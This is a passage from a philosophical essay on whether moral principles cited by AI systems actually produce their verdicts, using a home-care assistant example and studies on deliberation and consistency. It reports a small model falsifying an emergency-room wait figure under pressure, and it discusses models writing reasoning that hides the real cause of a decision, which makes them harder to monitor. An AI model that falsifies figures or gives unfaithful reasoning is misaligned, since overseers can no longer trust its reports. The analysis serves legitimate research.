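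The 100 disclosures are harder to explain. The risk did matter, since the rule would have blocked them at a risk of 0.3. But "prevent serious harm" suggests that the assistant discloses whenever there is serious danger, which is untrue for the 300 patients in the bottom-left cell. An accurate message would be "your daughter asked twice, and no rule forbade telling her". If the assistant prints a positive principle instead, it rationalizes the proposal, even though it describes the check correctly.

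A veto log also omits those 300 patients, because the component proposed nothing for the rule to block. This may be acceptable for a weapon, where the main danger is an attack that should not happen, but in home care, failing to propose an action can be just as harmful as proposing the wrong one.

If the designer added a second rule that blocks silence when the chance of harm is at least 0.6, the two rules would decide every case, and version D would behave exactly like version A. With a veto, a learned component decides only the cases where the rules allow more than one answer, and the original objection still applies to those cases.

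### Solving judgments and rules together

A veto always gives the rule priority. Some designers want rules and learned judgments to be able to change each other, because a learned judgment may show that a rule is too crude. Delphi, the network trained on people's moral judgments, was a bottom-up system, but its developers also saw a need for principles. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) says that ethics requires "work from both ends": common sense should sometimes modify a theory, and justice should sometimes overrule a widely held belief.

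One way to build this is to give every learned judgment and every written rule a weight, then have a program called a solver find the combination of judgments and rules that gives up the least total weight. Another system, by Alcaraz and colleagues, uses cases with known answers to estimate how much each explicit reason weighs, then weighs the reasons for and against a new action. It can also represent facts that strengthen, weaken or cancel a reason without being reasons themselves. For example, a promise might count for less if someone obtained it by a trick.

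Version E of the assistant uses a solver. The patient's risk is low, but his daughter has asked twice, and the system starts with three statements:

- The learned component judges that telling her is acceptable, with a weight of 5.
- The learned component judges that he is not in serious danger, with a weight of 2.
- A written rule says not to disclose unless he is in serious danger, with a weight of 6.

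These can't all be true, so the solver has to reject at least one. The penalty for each possible answer is the weight of what it rejects.

| Possible answer | What the solver rejects | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tell her, and he is not in serious danger | The rule | 6 |
| Tell her, and he is in serious danger | The judgment that he is safe | 2 |
| Keep quiet, and he is not in serious danger | The judgment that telling her is acceptable | 5 |
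| Keep quiet, and he is in serious danger | Both learned judgments | 7 |

The solver's optimal answer is to tell her and conclude that he is in serious danger. It keeps both the rule and the disclosure by changing which facts it accepts. Haidt suspected something much like this of people who believed that life begins at conception because they already thought abortion was wrong. "Prevent serious harm" now fits the decision perfectly, but only because the solver adopted the belief that he is in serious danger.

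The designer can prevent this by fixing the factual judgments before the solver runs. Only the first and third answers are then available, and the assistant keeps quiet because 5 is less than 6, so the rule has overturned the component's moral judgment.

The decision still depends on the weights. If the daughter's third call raises the weight on disclosure from 5 to 7, the assistant breaks the rule. A very large weight on the rule would prevent that but would also make the rule a veto. The designer should at least have the solver record which statements it rejected and their weights. The patient could then see whether the assistant had overridden a rule or decided against its own evidence that he was in danger.

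### Reasoning over a written policy

Few moral policies come with exact weights or thresholds, and a language model can read one written in ordinary prose. OpenAI introduced a method called deliberative alignment in 2024 to train models to reason over safety policies before answering. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. Developers label each user request with a safety category.
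2. They give a reasoning model the request and the relevant policies, and it writes out its reasoning and a response.
3. They train a model to produce that reasoning and response when it receives the request.

In OpenAI's original version, the same model could fill both roles. Other researchers have since used stronger models to teach weaker ones. *STAR-1* (2025) sets out a policy for each of eight safety categories, with an objective and rules for responding, and uses these policies to generate reasoning for a training set of about 1,000 examples.

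A model can also consult the policy as it answers. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) had models reason about written specifications for behaviour and for safety, then revise the whole answer. Leaving out any of the method's three steps lowered the scores that other language models gave the answers. Considering only one of the two specifications improved the results slightly. This is reasonable evidence that the deliberation changed the answers, though average scores can't show which rule changed a particular answer.

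Version F of the assistant reads a policy that permits disclosure only if the chance of serious harm is at least 0.6. It writes that a man's risk is 0.7, which is above the threshold, so it should tell his daughter, and then it tells her. An engineer can test whether the policy made a difference by changing 0.6 to 0.8 and running the case again. If the assistant still tells her, the policy wasn't controlling the decision.

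That test is easy only when the model receives the policy along with the case. If it learned the policy in training, she may have to retrain the model to change the policy.

Some ways of judging these systems also leave out how the answer came about. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) defines the usual goal with a function V(S, *x*, *y*), which equals 1 if answer *y* to request *x* complies with the specifications S, and 0 otherwise. The function does not include the reasoning that came before the answer. Suppose version F discloses only because the daughter asked twice, but its reasoning mentions only the risk of 0.7. The disclosure complies with the policy, so it scores 1, as it would if the risk had been the real reason.

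### Whether deliberation changes what a model does

*Principled Under Pressure* offers some of the best evidence that reasoning about a moral choice can affect it. In one scenario, a hospital administrator must report the average emergency-room wait, which was 38 minutes. A figure below 30 would earn a bonus that pays for three jobs, including the administrator's own. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, judged that 38 was the right figure to enter. But when the researcher put the model in the administrator's place and asked for an immediate choice, it entered 29 in 20 of 32 runs.

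*Principled Under Pressure* then asked models to think about what was at stake before acting. Writing more text might by itself have changed what the models did, so in a comparison condition they restated the situation in detail without evaluating it, with the same limit on length. The experiment covered OLMo-3 and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two models in the study that tended to act against their own judgment under pressure.

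The table shows how much each condition changed the probability of the option that broke the norm, in percentage points.

| Comparison | OLMo-3 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Moral reasoning against restating the situation | −7.7 | −35.0 |
| Moral reasoning against a restatement that was cut off | −11.2 | −32.0 |
| Naming the norm before restating, against restating alone | −2.5 | Not tested |
| Moral reasoning against restating, with the pressure removed | −5.2 | −20.8 |

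The second row matters because OLMo-3 finished its reasoning within the limit in only 8% of runs, compared with 90% for Llama 3.1. OLMo-3 did worse when its restatement was cut off, so being forced to answer early doesn't explain the improvement. The two models were also tested on different sets of scenarios, so their effect sizes aren't comparable.

The third row is the most relevant to the objection. In OLMo-3, a single sentence naming the norm, with no reasoning about it, produced about a third of the effect (plausible range 18% to 64%), so the written norm made some difference to the choice. The last row shows that deliberation also helped when there was no incentive to misbehave.

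In most of these scenarios, the option that followed the norm was also the less harmful one. To separate following the norm from reducing harm, the study added 264 scenarios in which following a written approval procedure would let someone absent suffer an imminent loss. The model could follow the procedure, break it openly to prevent the loss, or contact the approver, which would respect the rule but take too long.

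Deliberation again made the models less likely to break the rule, even though breaking it now protected someone. OLMo-3 moved towards following the procedure and Llama 3.1 towards contacting the approver, though the effect on Llama 3.1 was only about a seventh as large as before. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B chose to protect the absent person in 140 of 258 scenarios when it answered immediately, but in only 65 when it reasoned first.

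Deliberation can make a rule affect a decision whether or not the rule is good. If one of these models had cited the approval procedure, its explanation might well have been accurate, even if its decision was worse than the one it would have made without thinking.

The study was limited to small models choosing from short fixed lists of options, and the table covers only scenarios that had already tempted the model being tested. The results show the effect of reasoning in general, not whether a principle that a model mentioned in one answer caused that answer.

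### When the written reasoning isn't where the choice happens

If a model can solve a problem only by writing out the steps, those steps must help produce the answer. This gives some assurance that its written reasoning matters, but less than it used to. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models can now solve much harder problems without writing out their reasoning.

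The finding shows that models have more capacity to choose moral verdicts in advance and then write reasoning to fit, but not that they do so. They probably had enough capacity already for simple cases, since seeing that 0.7 is greater than 0.6 doesn't require long reasoning.

An engineer can test version F by changing "his risk is 0.7" to "his risk is 0.3" in both the case file and the model's written reasoning, then letting the model continue. If it still discloses, the reasoning about risk didn't control that decision. If it stops disclosing, the information about risk mattered, but she would have to change the reasoning alone to find out whether the written steps mattered.

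### What the rules cost

Rule-first designs are easiest to check when the rules are few and exact, but such rules are also the most likely to handle an unusual patient badly. Version A protects the secrets of a man whose estimate is 0.59 and discloses those of a man at 0.60, although no nurse would see a moral difference between them. *A Pluralist Hybrid Model For Moral AIs* discusses Dancy's stronger view that no general principle can capture how all the relevant facts interact.

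Kim and colleagues reply that engineers have plenty of experience with large sets of rules, since more than 100,000 lines of code already regulate an ordinary car. They add that engineers can revise an ethical system through several versions, as they do with other software. But a large program is useful here only if someone knows which rules to write. Every exception also makes the program harder to check and adds another rule it can cite.

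The rule may also reduce accuracy. Suppose experienced nurses decide 1,000 cases, and a purely learned component agrees with them in 930 while version A agrees in only 880. The rule appears to cause 50 more wrong decisions. But if the nurses gave in to persistent relatives in 40 of those 50 cases, part of the learned component's higher agreement came from copying their mistakes. Someone would have to examine the disagreements to determine how much the rule reduces accuracy.

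A faithful explanation can be unsatisfying. Lindner and Möllney mention the philosopher Michael Stocker's example of visiting a friend in hospital. "Visiting you does not cause harm" might correctly state the principle that permitted the visit, but the friend hopes to hear that the visitor cares. A designer who wants warmer explanations may be tempted to add a separate program to write them, which would reintroduce version B's method.

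The table shows the designs' scores, with version B for comparison. The scores apply only if nobody can change the written rules while the system is deciding a case.

| Design | Can the rule alter the verdict? | Is the rule fixed before the verdict? | How many rules could fit? | Is the record made at decision time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A: verdict computed from a rule | Yes | Yes | One, if it has an exact threshold | Yes, if the system saves the formula and the estimates |
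| Version D: veto | Only by blocking a proposal | Yes | One for a refusal, possibly many for an approval | Yes for the check, but not for why the component made its proposal |
| Version E: judgments and rules solved together | Yes, if its weight is large enough | Yes, but the facts may not be | Several, limited by their weights | Yes, if the solver records what it rejected |
| Version F: reasoning over a policy | Sometimes, which needs testing | Yes, but the model chooses which passages to apply | Many, if the policy is long or vague | Yes, but it may leave out the real cause |
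| Version B: principle found afterwards | No | The list is, but the choice from it is not | As many as the list allows | No |

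## Whether a principle supplied after the decision is still worth having

According to premise 4 of the objection, an explanation that does not identify what produced the verdict fails to serve the purposes people want explanations for. This is truer of some purposes than of others. Version B of the home-care assistant is a good test because we know how it works. It tells the daughter about her father's refusals because she asked twice, and then prints "prevent serious harm".

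### What people use an explanation for

The daughter mainly wants to know whether the assistant was right to tell her, and the printed principle helps her somewhat. It draws her attention to her father's risk, which she can look into. If the chance of serious harm really is 0.7, that is a good reason for telling her, whatever caused the assistant to do so. But version B searches only for principles that support what it has done and never prints the case for keeping quiet, so she has to work out that case herself.

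Whether the printed principle helps someone contest a decision depends on who hears the complaint. In their reply to Cushman, Ellis and Schwitzgebel describe an open exchange of reasons, in which you can change someone's mind by showing that her conclusion is wrong, that her reason is false, or that the reason doesn't support the conclusion. If she is rationalizing, attacking the reason achieves nothing, because she will give another. The patient has this problem with version B, which would just print another principle. He would do better with a human reviewer who holds the company to the reason it gave. If the assistant cited serious harm and there was no danger, the reviewer can uphold his complaint without knowing anything about the learned component.

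The printed principle can be worse than nothing for predicting the next decision. Suppose version B handles the same 1,000 patients as version D did, 400 of whom are in serious danger. Someone who takes "prevent serious harm" as version B's policy will predict its decision correctly for 550 patients: the 100 in danger whose relatives ask twice, and the 450 out of danger whose relatives ask once. Someone who has never read an explanation and guesses that the assistant always keeps quiet will be correct for 750.

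An engineer looking for a fault has the same trouble. She reads "prevent serious harm", checks the part of the system that estimates risk, finds it accurate and stops looking. The patient also can't tell from the printed principles whether his assistant is discreet. He learns only which considerations the designers thought respectable, because the list would have been the same whatever the component had learned.

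Premise 4 is too sweeping. A rationalization can help someone judge a decision and sometimes contest it, but it is of little use for predicting decisions, finding faults or understanding the system.

### Justification without explanation

Some philosophers and lawyers think that judging the decision is what matters most. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, argue roughly as follows:

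1. People ask for explanations of AI decisions because they want to know whether to trust the system.
2. Trust does not require understanding.
3. An explanation has to give the reasons that actually moved the system, and current methods can't recover these from a complex network.
4. A justification only has to give good reasons for the decision, and people can supply those afterwards.
5. So people can trust a justifiable system even if nobody can explain it.

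Their example for step 2 is paracetamol, which millions of people take although scientists still don't fully understand how it relieves pain. For step 3 they discuss LIME, a popular method for explaining a network's output. When a bank's network refuses Steve a loan, LIME builds a much simpler model that also refuses Steve, and reports how heavily that model weighs his income and debts. Another applicant, Stacey, would get different weights, because a simple model that matches the network on one case can't match it on every case. Version B has a similar defect, since it fits a principle to one verdict at a time.

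Step 4 rests on a comparison with the courts. An appeal judge asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, without asking whether that judge, a former prosecutor, was secretly inclined to believe the police.

This argument gives Version B only limited support, because Version B uses a program to look up a fitting principle. Babic and colleagues want people to do the moral reasoning, and they say that justifications should generally not be automated.

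There is also a gap between steps 4 and 5, because step 4 is about justifying a decision and step 5 is about trusting a system. Babic and colleagues conclude in one place that the model only has to be justifiable, and in another that it has to be "reliable and justifiable". The second version is much more plausible, mainly because it requires reliability. People trust the next paracetamol tablet because the drug was tested on many patients, not because someone gave a good defence of the last tablet. Similarly, a risk of 0.7 may fully justify telling this daughter, but it doesn't show that the system will decide well tomorrow, when another relative asks twice about a patient whose risk is 0.3.

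Babic and colleagues could answer that a justification should cover the whole pattern of decisions. In one of their examples, an algorithm ranks 100 people waiting for a kidney and puts 50 young, healthy Black patients below 50 older white patients in poor health. They find it hard to see how anyone could justify this, and people can object to it without knowing how the algorithm works. Version B is also unjustifiable when judged this way. Among the 1,000 patients above, it exposes 150 who are in no serious danger and does not alert the relatives of 300 who are.

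This form of the defence works, but it no longer depends on the printed principles, because a reviewer finds the pattern by counting outcomes, not by reading the log. Her count is also reliable only while the system and its patients stay much the same.

Babic and colleagues give another example that seems to count against them. They imagine a transparent kidney allocation algorithm that is fair except that it lowers a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. They use it to show, correctly, that understanding a system needn't make people trust it. But people would be right to want to know about the car, and they would never learn of it from a list of good reasons for each allocation. Babic and colleagues also accept that an appeal court should care if the trial judge took a bribe, even if the written reasons are sound.

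Their argument does support a change of label. Version B could print "preventing serious harm would justify this disclosure, but the assistant made it because your daughter asked twice". The patient would then know that the principle is only a justification. If nobody knows the cause, the assistant could print that the cause is unknown.

### What people gain from rationalizing

Some psychologists suspect that rationalization is useful because people do it constantly. Cushman argues that instinct, habit and social norms produce much of what people do, and that they contain useful information people have never put into words. For example, an infant pulls back from a high edge by instinct, without any beliefs about heights. If she explains this to herself by supposing that heights are dangerous, she gains a true belief, even though it isn't why she pulled back.

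Cushman's best example comes from Fiji, where a taboo forbids pregnant and nursing women to eat certain seafood, most of it toxic. Most mothers obey simply because it is the norm. A mother who concludes that she avoids this seafood because it is dangerous has misdescribed her motive. But she can now work out that she shouldn't feed it to her baby or to someone who is ill, which she could not have learned from the taboo alone.

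Cushman calls this a "useful fiction". It is useful only if the process behind the action tends to produce good actions and the person then reasons with her new belief. Version B might meet the first requirement, since a second request can be a sign of danger, and a principle drawn from that pattern would be worth having. But the designers wrote "prevent serious harm" in advance, so it isn't drawn from that pattern, and version B makes no further use of it.

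In a reply published alongside Cushman's article, Stephen and Jonathan Weinberg argue that evolution and practice are poor guides to modern decisions that give people little feedback. For example, a young worker might unconsciously copy older colleagues who rely on their pensions, and find reasons for saving very little, even though his own pension may be far less generous. He would be more likely to notice the difference if he knew he was copying them. In another reply, Jake Quilty-Dunn argues that rationalization mostly protects people's opinion of themselves. He cites an experiment in which people who had just eaten beef jerky were less inclined to believe that cows have emotions than people who had eaten cashews, even though eating beef provides no evidence about cows' emotions.

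Several critics, including Stafford in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, also question how much people's beliefs change. In one study that Cushman had relied on, researchers tricked people into thinking they had chosen one holiday destination over another, and the participants' preferences shifted by 0.06 of a point on a six-point scale. Cushman replies that the study deliberately made the choice meaningless, so a sensible person would learn almost nothing from it. This reply is reasonable, but it leaves the theory with little direct evidence. Cushman now distinguishes self-serving rationalization from the kind that improves reasoning, and accepts that the key question is whether the second kind happens.

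Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier reply that rationalizations are mainly for other people. They point out that people rationalize less when their actions are private. In one study, asking people to justify their choices made participants in Hong Kong more likely to pick a compromise option and participants in the United States less likely to. Both groups shifted toward the choice their own culture would approve of.

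This fits a wider theory Mercier developed with the anthropologist Dan Sperber, that reasoning evolved mainly to persuade others and to evaluate what they say. People are biased when they argue for their own side but more demanding about other people's arguments. A group can therefore reach good answers even if every speaker is an advocate.

A reason found after the decision can still help a listener. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Some people see at once that the ball costs 5 cents, but can't say why until they think about it. Their explanation didn't produce the answer, but it lets anyone check that a $1.05 bat and a 5-cent ball come to $1.10.

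Moral reasons are harder to check, so a listener needs to hear both sides. Version B would be more useful to the daughter if a second program printed the best case for keeping quiet. She would still have to scrutinize both arguments, but *Critical or Compliant?* suggests that people tend to trust a model's moral reasoning when they agree with its verdict.

The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti defends confabulation on different grounds. People who confabulate about a choice usually have no access to the true explanation, so they couldn't have given it instead. Offering some explanation helps them see themselves as competent and coherent agents, although it may also lead them to further badly grounded beliefs. This defence is sensible for people, but it doesn't apply to version B, because its developers could easily record that the daughter asked twice, and an ordinary program has no self-confidence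 to maintain.

### When a late principle binds later decisions

A more promising defence looks at how the speaker behaves afterwards. Altay and Mercier think that someone who rationalizes tells her listeners that she shares their values, acted on them, and will go on following them. She may keep that promise even though her claim about the past is false. They think rationalizations would be largely worthless without the promise, and that people keep it because others think less of those who don't.

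Suppose the human carer falsely wrote "to prevent harm" in the log and her colleagues believed her. The next time a persistent relative rings about a patient who is in no danger, she has to keep quiet or look like a hypocrite. The principle now constrains what she does, even though it played no part in her first decision.

There is some evidence that defending a position makes people more likely to hold it. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports two choice blindness experiments in Sweden with 372 people in all. Participants marked on a tablet how far they agreed with 12 political statements, such as that the state should take schools back from local councils. The software moved two of their answers to the opposite side of the scale, and the experimenter then went over four answers with them, including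 those two. Half of the participants only had to confirm each answer, and the other half also had to explain it. Everyone rated the statements again a few minutes later, and again about a week later.

Participants corrected about half of the altered answers, and their opinions on those statements hardly changed. When they accepted an altered answer, their opinions moved towards it. On a 100-point scale, those who had only confirmed the answer moved by about 20 points within minutes, and those who had also explained it moved by about 30. After a week, the shifts were still about 10 and 20 points. By then, participants' ratings were on the opposite side of the scale from their original answers for between 41% and 47% of the altered answers they had accepted, compared with 12% to 17% of the unaltered answers.

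The extra effect of explaining is less certain than it looks from these figures. People who had to explain their answers also corrected slightly more of the altered ones, so those who accepted an altered answer may have differed between the two groups. Across all altered answers, corrected or not, explaining added only about 3 points, which was not statistically significant in either experiment. Talking for longer about an accepted answer made no clear difference either. A grant report from the Portuguese foundation Fundação Bial offers some support for the effect, proposing that explaining an answer can shift people's attitudes whether or not they believe the answer is their own.

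Strandberg and colleagues also asked about the same statements each time. Their results show that an opinion can persist after the trick that produced it. The argument from commitment depends on a further claim, which they don't show, that a general principle someone cites once will govern her decisions in new cases. In another reply to Cushman, researchers who run such experiments report that some participants accept a swapped choice, argue for it, and later go back to their original choice as if they had never made the argument.

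People at least remember what they said, and other people remind them. Version B carries nothing over between runs, so printing "prevent serious harm" on Monday has no effect when it runs the same search on Tuesday. The reasons a language model gives remain in its input for the rest of the conversation and may influence what it does next. In a new conversation, they have no effect unless someone has stored them and the model receives them, or developers have trained the model on them.

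Suppose version G of the assistant begins like version B but stores each principle it cites as a rule. On Monday, the daughter asks twice, her father's risk is 0.7, and the assistant tells her and prints "prevent serious harm". It then stores the rule that it may tell relatives only when the chance of serious harm is at least 0.6. On Tuesday, another relative asks twice about a patient at 0.3, and the rule blocks the disclosure. Monday's explanation was a rationalization, but the stored principle affects decisions from Tuesday on, so premise 1 of the objection no longer holds for every verdict.

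The designer has to decide what citing a principle commits the assistant to. If the assistant may disclose only when there is serious danger, version G now works like version D. If the assistant must also disclose whenever there is serious danger, version G works like version A.

The stored rule also has to be hard to escape. If version G could cite honesty in Tuesday's case and then store it as a further ground for disclosure, it would soon have stored every principle on its list and would block nothing. A designer could prevent this by requiring a person to approve each new ground. The company could also promise to compensate any patient whose secret the assistant reveals in violation of a principle it has already cited. The assistant's inconsistency would then have a consequence that the company cares about, just as the carer cares about a damaged reputation.

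### Consistent but wrong

The value of a commitment depends on the principle. If version G had happened to cite "respect for family ties" on Monday, it might consistently tell close relatives everything from then on. Participants in Strandberg and colleagues' experiments adopted opinions that software had assigned to them, so there was no reason to expect their new opinions to be better than the old ones.

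De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, found that training can improve one kind of consistency without improving moral judgment. They tested whether a language model that learns to argue well about moral dilemmas also learns to judge them well. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels such as *Les Misérables* and used a logic program to check that each one, as formally encoded, involved two duties that a person could fulfil separately but not together. They paired each dilemma with each of five ethical frameworks, including utilitarianism and Kant's ethics, to make 780 tasks.

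The training was a tournament that the model judged itself:

1. A small version of Google's Gemma 4 wrote eight arguments about a dilemma from the assigned framework.
2. The same model compared every pair of arguments, once in each order, which made 56 comparisons. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.
3. Reinforcement learning made arguments like the winners more likely. It acted directly only on the visible answers, not on the reasoning the model wrote beforehand.

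The table shows how the model did on tests it had not trained on.

| What the test measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed when the two options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gave indirect, hedged advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sided with whoever told the story, on both sides of a dispute | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
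| Picked the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became firmer and steadier, but it was no better at resisting a one-sided story and slightly worse at interpreting fables. It also used "must" and "should" more often. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts uses the easiest premise available, which is the one the user supplied. They warn that their method could produce "persuasive rationalizations for a predetermined verdict", and they have not released the trained models.

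The study trained only one small model, once in each configuration. It counts a verdict as consistent if it stays the same when the options are swapped, which is different from keeping to a principle one has cited. A model could pass this test and still cite harm today and honesty tomorrow. The study therefore supports the worry about commitment only indirectly, by showing that consistency is easy to mistake for good judgment.

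Commitment is still useful despite this worry. If version G always follows "respect for family ties", the patient can predict what it will tell his daughter and decide what to confide. An engineer who thinks the principle is bad knows which rule to change, and changing it will change the verdicts. Whether the rule is right is a separate question, and a good way to answer it is the sort of justification that Babic and colleagues want, in which people do the moral reasoning. That should happen before version G stores the rule, because telling a relative a secret can't be undone.
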